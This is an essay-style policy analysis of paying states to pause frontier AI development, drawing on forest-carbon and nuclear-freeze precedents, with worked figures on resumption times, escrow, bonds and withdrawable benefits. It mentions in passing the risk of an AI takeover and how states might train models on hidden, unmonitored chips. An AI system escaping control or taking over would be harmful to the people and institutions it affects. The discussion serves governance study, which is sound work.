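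Tests of finished models have the same problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation of public models for METR, found that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. A model can score higher because of better methods or more computing, so these results can't be converted directly into a saving in operations.

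| Change to the example | Days at the start | Days after a two-year freeze |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 579 | 64 |
| New methods never reach the state | 579 | 579 |
| The model needs only 10^26 operations | 58 | 6 |
| The state's chips also grow 2.5-fold a year | 579 | 10 |
| Methods improve ninefold a year | 579 | 7 |
| The payer removes nine chips in ten | 5,787 | 643 |

An error in the number of chips or operations changes the estimated time proportionally, but an error in the yearly rate of improvement compounds. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace gives estimates from 33 days down to 19 hours after two years. The shortest estimates are unrealistic because developers also need time to prepare data, fix failed runs and test the result. If the payer had also removed the data centres, rebuilding them would add months. Finke cites four months as the fastest construction of a leading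 data centre so far.

A state can breach the draft treaty long before it has a dangerous model. The same 50,000 chips would pass its limit of 10^24 operations in 14 hours. A cluster of 16 chips, the largest allowed outside monitored sites, would take about five years.

### Catching up

After the payments ended, the forest owners in Uganda went back to clearing trees at close to the usual rate, so their villages kept the gain in tree cover they had made over other villages. Paying a state to pause AI development may produce a less lasting gain, because researchers elsewhere can improve the methods the state will use when it resumes.

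In the example, a state that starts at once finishes on day 579. If it waits for better methods, the best day to start is about day 185, and it finishes on day 517. After a freeze, it finishes later than day 517, but the delay is shorter than the freeze.

| Length of freeze | Finishing day | Delay compared with day 517 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 558 | 41 days |
| 2 years | 795 | 278 days |
| 5 years | 1,829 | 1,312 days |

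Two years of payment therefore buy about nine months, and one year buys six weeks.

The table also shows that the payer can lose at most 517 days this way, however long the freeze lasts, because a state cannot save more time than it would originally have needed. A state only two months from the forbidden level could make up no more than two months. If every country restricted research and methods stopped improving, a state could make up no time.

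That limit applies to a single fixed level. A state may also want to regain the position it would have held without the freeze, which requires advancing faster than before. A programme two years behind would close the gap in two years at double its old pace, but would need almost seven years at 1.3 times that pace. If it also stopped buying chips, it may be unable to buy two years' worth at once, much as North Korea never recovered the plutonium its reactor would have produced had it not been idle.

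### Capability that grows during the freeze

A state's capacity to build AI can grow throughout a freeze. A landowner paid not to clear forest may face rising crop prices, but felling trees does not become nine times easier in two years. Finke warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse on a fixed date can use the time before then to prepare.

Chips also stay in working order if they have other uses, whereas North Korea's unfinished reactors had none and decayed. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of computing that companies spend on making AI more capable. In its example, a company cuts that share from 64 to 19 percent and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent. Customers would then be paying to maintain the chips the company would need to resume making AI more capable.

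A payer can offset better methods by requiring the state to give up chips. To keep the resumption time at 579 days while methods improve threefold a year, the state would have to give up two-thirds of its remaining chips every year. Its 50,000 chips would fall to about 16,700 after one year and 5,600 after two. Few governments would accept that, since the same chips run permitted AI services.

The draft treaty's ban on research would let states keep more of their chips, but it would have to stop sudden advances as well as gradual ones. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

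### What inspectors can see

Satellites can show a cleared hectare within days, whereas someone can copy a model's weights without leaving any visible sign. But a forest payer also needs to know how much carbon was lost, and official figures for the Lionshead fire were still missing five years later. Large AI training runs are easier to detect than copied weights because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, both of which inspectors can trace.

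Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on AI research short of switching the chips off depends on audited reports of how companies use them. Even a rule that never mentions computing can fail if a company does the forbidden work on unmonitored chips, and it is hard to prove that no such chips exist.

As methods improve, inspectors have to watch smaller clusters. A run of 10^26 operations takes 579 days on 5,000 chips, but if methods improve threefold each year, the same result would take 64 days after two years. Scher and colleagues fear that ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough, and doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. backslashN worries that if leading models already need little computing, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough, which would undermine AI 2040's case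 for publishing research.

For model weights, a payer could define the violation as running a forbidden model, not as possessing the file. Serving millions of users takes many chips, which inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding. But they could miss a few copies that a state ran for its own researchers, so this rule protects better against wide deployment than against secret preparation.

### Whether a pause that ends is worth buying

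Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the value of extra time depends on when it comes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He thinks current models are worth studying, so another year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Researchers would have to spend that time on alignment, which means getting AI to reliably do what people intend.

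Amodei does not want to stop AI development altogether. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and people can build it safely. Scher and colleagues are less confident about safety. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short, and they want governments to be ready to wait for decades.

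The delays now proposed or in use are much shorter. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait almost worthless and argues that development has to stop. Häggström assumes that six more generations of models will be enough to reach a critical level. Waiting 14 days at each generation would add up to 12 weeks, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei wants. Both totals overstate the delay because other research continues during each wait.

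Critics of temporary pauses can argue that a pause can leave governments and safety researchers much less time to react once the state resumes. In the two-year example, the forbidden model arrives about nine months later than it otherwise would, but the time from resuming to finishing falls from 19 months to two.

Which effect matters more depends on how much the extra time reduces risk. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10 percent without a pause, and each extra year of safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk. Two extra years would reduce it to 6.4 percent, so a rushed restart would have to raise the risk by more than half to cancel the benefit. If catching up after the pause leaves only nine extra months, the risk falls to about 8.5 percent, and a restart that raised it by a fifth would wipe out the gain. The case for a pause is much stronger if it also limits chips and research,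 because those limits would slow the catching up.

Other countries' progress also limits what one state's restraint is worth. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. Paying a state that is already behind would delay the first dangerous system even less, unless the leading countries also held back.

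Temporary carbon storage has a lasting benefit if it continues past the peak in warming. An AI pause could also have a lasting benefit if, before it ended, researchers solved the main safety problems or governments built lasting controls. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap on computing for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would gain about a year. They think that is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to put a more durable agreement in place.

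Finke reviewed major arms control and environmental agreements and found that none specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. For a pause in AI development, Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new international organisation would work out what has to be true before development can safely continue.

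## Which forest payment rules would work for an AI agreement

Several published plans for AI agreements would reward states for joining, but they cover what to offer in more detail than when to pay or what to do after a reversal. Forest programmes have had to decide both. Hardly anyone has applied their remedies to AI, so much of the reasoning below comes from the forest and nuclear cases and from simple arithmetic.

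### What AI proposals would give and withdraw

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested an international body that would offer its safe technology to countries that accepted stricter regulation or limits on military AI. A draft treaty from the same year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), asked members only to collaborate in good faith on spreading the benefits of safe AI, a promise so vague that a state would have little to lose by breaking the rules.

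*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) made a more definite proposal, under which member states would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits, and keep chips and cloud computing from outsiders who might undercut them. The benefits, which could include cash or subsidised models, would compensate members for the cost of regulation. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of advanced hardware and software. But members could keep developing AI under safety rules, so the plan would pay them to regulate AI rather than to stop developing it.

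Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, sort the possible benefits into resources such as computing power, access to finished AI systems, and money. They suggest that frontier states, the few that host the most advanced developers, could make benefits conditional on joining safety agreements. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) found that security agreements often offer benefits to persuade states to join or stay. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still listed how to share benefits globally as an open research question.

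*Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026), a general work on game theory, sets limits on the price of compliance. A payer will offer at most what it would lose if the other party deviated, and the recipient will accept anything that covers its gain from deviating. If the gain is larger than the loss, no price suits both. The payer need not be the stronger party. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that a country behind in AI could offer concessions to persuade the leader to join.

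### Why states cannot pool restraint

A forest buffer pool works when one tonne can replace another and losses are small and separate. No published proposal appears to have tested this idea on AI. In an AI pool, each state would forgo development for longer than the payer had paid for, and the extra months would go into a reserve.

Those months could not make up for another state resuming development. If one of ten states that had held back builds a dangerous model, nine more years of restraint by the others do not remove it. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to cover every country because otherwise the less cautious ones will carry on.

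One state's restraint can slow another's progress, but not by an equal amount. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. At the start, about 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from picking up the leader's advances. A pause by the leader therefore slows the follower a great deal, but the leader does not slow if the follower pauses.

Nor are the losses separate. If each resumption prompts k others on average, and each of those does the same, one resumption in a large group becomes

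1 / (1 − k)

in total. That is two if k is 0.5 and five if k is 0.8. If k is 1 or more, the whole agreement may collapse. The later resumptions can also do more harm than the first. In an example with two countries, Gan assumes a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if both hold back, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. These are chosen figures, not estimates, but they show how a second resumption could add twice as much risk as the first.

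In Gan's model, when inspectors catch one country advancing in secret, the penalty is that the other restarts its own programme to protect its position. A forest pool compensates for a loss by cancelling credits, whereas this penalty makes the original loss worse.

Replenishment would work only for breaches that stop short of the forbidden level, because extra restraint cannot make up for reaching it. For example, a state that exceeded a computing limit for three months and then stopped could add unpaid months of restraint at the end to make up for the time it had saved.

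### A reserve of money

The payers could keep a reserve of money instead. If a state resumed AI development, the fund could compensate the states that had kept their promises, but it could not undo what that state had built. A forest programme can use money to buy replacement credits, but an AI fund would have no equivalent to buy.

The money might do more good by keeping other states from resuming too. Suppose one state resumes AI development, and this raises the gain from resuming by $4 billion for each of the nine states still holding back. The fund would need $36 billion to cover the increase. This could work for states that mainly want income or a commercial position, but a government that expects a rival to use AI against it may refuse any sum.

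The fund would also have the same weakness as California's pool in a year of severe fires, because all nine claims would come at once. If it spent everything on the first resumption, it would have nothing left for a second.

### Payments that keep up with the gain

When prices are steady, a yearly payment to a forest owner only has to match a year's income from clearing. A yearly payment to a state that forgoes AI development may have to keep rising, because the state could gain more from development each year as methods improve and chips accumulate.

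Gan quantifies part of this effect. If both countries pause while their computing capacity doubles every six months, the gap in capability stays the same. But the time the follower would need to reach the leader's frozen level falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. These numbers come from an illustrative scenario, and Gan's model contains no payments. The link to the price of restraint is an inference that resuming development becomes more attractive when the follower can reach the same capability sooner.

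Let G be what a state would gain by resuming on a given date instead of holding back for good, and let V be the value on that date of the payments still to come. The state does better by holding back only if

V ≥ G

on every date. Past payments do not appear in the condition, because the state keeps them either way.

Suppose the payer offers $10 billion at the end of each year for five years. The gain from resuming starts at $8 billion and grows by half each year. The table ignores interest.

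| Date | Gain from resuming ($ billion) | Still to lose if paid yearly | Still to lose if held until the end of year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year 1 | 8 | 50 | 50 |
| Start of year 2 | 12 | 40 | 50 |
| Start of year 3 | 18 | 30 | 50 |
| Start of year 4 | 27 | 20 | 50 |
| Start of year 5 | 40.5 | 10 | 50 |
| After the last payment | 60.8 | 0 | 0 |

With yearly payments, the condition fails at the start of year 4, when the state has $20 billion left to receive but would gain $27 billion by resuming development. The contract was generous in year 1, but each payment leaves the state with less to lose, while the gain from resuming keeps growing.

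Because the gain from resuming development is still rising, the state could collect the last two payments before it resumes, unless it fears that a rival will get there first. If it waits, the payer gets the five years it paid for but no lasting restraint. Any contract with a fixed end has this problem, because once the payments end, the state has no money to lose by resuming.

If the contract is renewed every year, so that five payments always lie ahead, a state always has $50 billion to lose by breaking it. That is enough to deter a breach until the start of year 6, when the gain from breaking the contract reaches $60.8 billion. Even a promise of $10 billion a year forever, worth $200 billion at an interest rate of 5 percent, is worth less than the gain by the start of year 9. The payments have to grow as fast as the gain, or the agreement has to slow the gain's growth by limiting chips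 and research.

The price is even higher if a state can hide its programme. If inspectors would catch it only half the time, the state expects to lose only half of V, so the payer has to put twice as much at stake.

Monitoring costs money too. Under Gan's cost assumptions, both countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating only until month 18.9 of a three-year pause. Halving the cost extends this to month 31.8. If the countries instead commit to equal safety research, and inspectors verify it, the limit moves to month 25.5 because cooperation is then safer and more valuable to both.

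A payment between two such countries would add nothing to their combined gain, but it could help where one gains much less than the other. In a variant of Gan's model, a race would give the leader 60 percent of the control over AI instead of half. The follower then gains less from cooperating, and the agreement can last only until month 2.9. A payment from the leader might extend it, though Gan does not test this.

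Finke recommends a five-year agreement with a possible two-year extension, and lets a state withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. The proposal does not cover payments. If a payer adopted those terms, a state that had paused for two years could give notice, wait four months and then, on the figures from the earlier worked example, train the forbidden model in 64 days. The payer would have about six months' warning. A withdrawing state should therefore forfeit money as well as future income. Otherwise it could leave as cheaply as a government can leave ART.

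### Money held back in escrow

Escrow changes the result in the table without raising the price. If the payer deposits $10 billion each year and the escrow holder releases nothing until the end of year 5, the state always has $50 billion to lose. On every date up to the start of year 5, that is more than the state would gain by resuming development. The payer doesn't need a court to recover the money, because the state never held it.

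Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, suggests that parties to an AI agreement could place valuable resources with a neutral third party and get them back if they kept their promises. A state that defected would lose its deposit, possibly to its competitor. Justen calls the idea speculative and does not work out the details, including who would hold the deposits and who would decide that a breach had occurred.

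Who holds the deposit matters because the government of the country where it is held can freeze it, as happened to Iran's funds abroad. Splitting the deposit among several countries would reduce that risk but give more governments a chance to interfere.

Deciding whether a state has breached the agreement is harder. Washington and Pyongyang each blamed the other for the end of the Agreed Framework, and an escrow holder would have had to choose between them. The contract could avoid some disputes by setting a default for when the parties disagree. For example, the holder could pay the state only after inspectors issue a clean report, so a state that shuts inspectors out gets nothing. The UN carbon market treats missing monitoring reports similarly, and like snapback, this rule denies the accused state's allies a veto. But a payer with influence over the inspectors could unfairly block payment.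 An independent panel with a short deadline would protect both sides better.

Long delays also hurt the state. A government that gives up AI income now may need money before the escrow opens, and its leaders may have left office by then. The payer could release part of each deposit every year and hold the rest. If it released $1 billion a year, the state would still have $46 billion to lose at the start of year 5.

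### A bond posted by the state

A state could post its own money as a bond and forfeit it if it resumed AI development. With yearly payments of $10 billion, the bond in the example would have to cover a gap of $7 billion at the start of year 4 and $30.5 billion at the start of year 5. Few governments could lock away that much. The payer's deposits are a more realistic bond, since the state earns them by forgoing development.

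*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines the related problem of a state that may gain a decisive advantage in AI and wants to avert a preventive war by showing a rival beforehand that it would not use that advantage against the rival's sovereignty. The signals the paper studies include tying one's hands and paying a cost up front. A bond ties the state's hands because, apart from lost interest, the state loses money only if it resumes development. Destroying chips is an up-front cost that also lengthens the resumption time.

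The state could combine the two by storing its chips in a neutral country, which would return them at the end or keep them after a breach. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, a bond of 45,000 chips would be worth only $1.4 billion, and it would lose value every year. The payer would benefit mainly because the state could not use the chips in the meantime. No published proposal appears to treat chips as a bond, although Scher and colleagues would place them under monitoring.

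A bond has an advantage over the threat to restart AI development, because forfeiting a bond doesn't require anyone to risk a race. When Gan replaces the example's mild risks with those of the underlying scenario, a race becomes so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach by restarting. The threat then deters nobody during the first six months.

### Benefits the payer can switch off

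A payer can also offer services that run on its own equipment. Dennis and colleagues note that providers can grant, adjust or withdraw access to cloud computing as needed. Justen notes that a provider that keeps a model's weights and lets the other state use the model online can end that access at any time. The provider can also slow the model down, filter its answers, or offer a version one to three generations old.

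| Benefit | What the payer can stop | What the state keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model online | All further use | Past answers and what people learned from them |
| Cloud computing | All further use | Results of past work |
| Chip supply | Further deliveries | Every chip already delivered |
| Model weights | Nothing | The whole model |

Chips already delivered add to a state's latent capability. In the earlier example, a state with 50,000 chips could train the forbidden model in 64 days after a two-year freeze. If the payer had rewarded the state with 25,000 chips a year, it would have 100,000 chips and need 32 days. Cutting off later deliveries would not lengthen that time. If the payer had instead provided 50,000 chips' worth of cloud computing from its own territory, withdrawing access would return the state to 64 days.

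O'Keefe also warns that badly designed benefits could let a state defect and keep the computing power and model weights. Controls built into chips might reduce this danger. Dennis and colleagues describe chips with adaptable limits on their use, but caution that such controls need much more research. In the meantime, cloud providers could check customers' workloads for signs of prohibited training.

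Online access also carries some risk. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which sharing AI technology narrows the gap between states and encourages the one behind to join the race. A state could use a strong model to improve its own research until the payer cut off access. Narrow applications, such as tools for medicine or farming, would help less with that research.

The threat of withdrawal works only while the state has no good alternative. A payer cannot withdraw a model that anyone can download, and a rival supplier could replace the chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments track AI hardware and keep its supply chain concentrated so that they can still restrain AI later. This would also keep chips valuable as a reward. According to O'Keefe, one Taiwanese company made 90 percent of advanced AI chips in 2024, but China was trying to build an independent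 industry.

Useful services may reduce a state's need to build advanced AI as well as reward its restraint. CNAS (2025), a US security think tank, recommends supporting AI applications abroad to reduce other countries' demand for advanced computing of their own. As with the wind farm that replaces coal, the state gets what it wanted AI for without building the most advanced systems. This does not help with a state that wants AI for military advantage. CNAS also supports building data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia under security safeguards, but hardware on the recipients' territory would be harder to take back.

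### A lower price for a state that keeps its chips

Australia issues fewer credits to landowners who promise to maintain their forest for only 25 years. A payer could likewise offer less to a state that keeps the means to resume AI development. There appears to be no published estimate of such a discount for AI, but we can derive one from the earlier example.

In that example, the state would finish the forbidden model on day 517 without an agreement. The table shows how much later it would finish after a two-year freeze if it gave up some of its 50,000 chips and could not replace them. The last column assumes the payer values each year of delay at $10 billion.

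| Chips the state keeps | Delay | Share of the two years | Most the payer should offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 278 days | 38% | $7.6 billion |
| Half | 342 days | 47% | $9.4 billion |
| One in ten | 765 days | 105% | $20.9 billion |

A state that keeps all its chips should therefore receive 62 percent less than the full price of two years' delay. Giving up half the chips barely changes this discount, because after two years of better methods the remaining half can still do the work in about four months. Giving up nine in ten makes the delay slightly longer than the freeze. The discount also shrinks as the agreement gets longer. For a state that keeps all its chips, it should be 89 percent for a one-year freeze but only 28 percent for a five-year one.

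Staff are harder to price. If training a new team would take a year, a state that keeps its old team saves up to a year when it resumes development, and at $10 billion a year the payer should offer up to $10 billion less. But a government cannot make its researchers forget what they know, so it could not act to reduce the discount. The payer might do better to fund safety work by those researchers, which would support the equal research commitments in Gan's model and let inspectors see what the researchers are doing.

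A discount makes the price fairer to the payer but doesn't make the state more likely to comply. A state that keeps its chips gains the most from resuming AI development, so it needs a bigger payment. If resuming is worth $8 billion to a state that keeps all its chips, no price will suit both sides, because the payer should offer at most $7.6 billion. Removing nine chips in ten raises the maximum the payer should offer and probably lowers what the state will ask.

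Paying for each year of delay resembles tonne-year crediting and has the same limits. A buyer of expiring forest credits could later replace them with permanent ones, but a payer for AI restraint has nothing permanent to buy. It can buy another year, probably at a higher price, or use the years it has bought to make later development safer.

### Paying states that threaten to develop AI

Payment can encourage the activity it is meant to stop. Justen warns that states expecting large rewards for slowing down might speed up first to gain bargaining power. A government has more room to do this than a Ugandan forest owner. North Korea ended its nuclear freeze and then offered to sell it again.

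The limits in *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* show why the tactic could work. A payer that does not know what the other party wants has to guard against the worst that party might do, so the most it will offer depends on the largest loss it could suffer. A state can raise that loss, and therefore the price, by building more data centres.

Forest programmes limit the incentive to inflate a baseline by fixing it in advance. The payer in an AI agreement could base each state's payment on the chips and models it had on a date before the negotiations began, and pay nothing for later additions. This removes the reward for a last-minute build-up but not the danger from it. If a state ignored the rule and came close to the forbidden level, the payer would be tempted to make an exception, which other governments would notice and might try to exploit.

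Offering the same benefits to every state that accepts the limits would also weaken the incentive to threaten. O'Keefe would open membership to most states willing to follow the rules, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that shared AI resources could attract countries far from the frontier. But paying $10 billion a year to each of five states with serious programmes costs $50 billion, while paying 50 states at that rate costs $500 billion, most of it to governments that could not have built the forbidden model anyway. Guyana's forest credits raise a similar problem, because a payer cannot easily tell whether a country held back or never intended to clear the forest. Cheap benefits such as online access suit a broad membership better than cash.

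### When the payer does not pay

The state being paid also has to trust the payer, because a payer that can cut off benefits after a breach can also cut them off when there hasn't been one. Dennis and colleagues warn that frontier states could break their promises and leave recipients more vulnerable than before, or use the threat of withdrawal to force other concessions. They point to foreign aid, where only five of 31 wealthy countries met the UN target in 2023.

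Terms of supply can change within months. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that divided the world into three groups for access to advanced US chips. The rule was due to take effect in May 2025, but the Trump administration had already signalled that it would repeal the rule, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A state that had given up its own AI programme for a place in the group with the most access would have had to negotiate again.

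Justen suggests small, reversible steps. China, for example, could halt an AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke its word. But the ability to restart, which protects the paused state, is also what the payer most wants to remove. Holding several years of payments in escrow, outside the payer's control, could ease this conflict. The paused state would then have less need to keep its chips as insurance, and could give up more of them as each deposit arrived.

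No deposit fully protects a paused state if the payer keeps developing AI. Justen fears that very advanced systems could let the leading country break nearly all its commitments with few consequences, and that other governments may refuse any deal once they expect this. The money in escrow would then be small compared with what that country had gained. The paused state would be safer if the payer accepted the same limits and opened its data centres to inspection.
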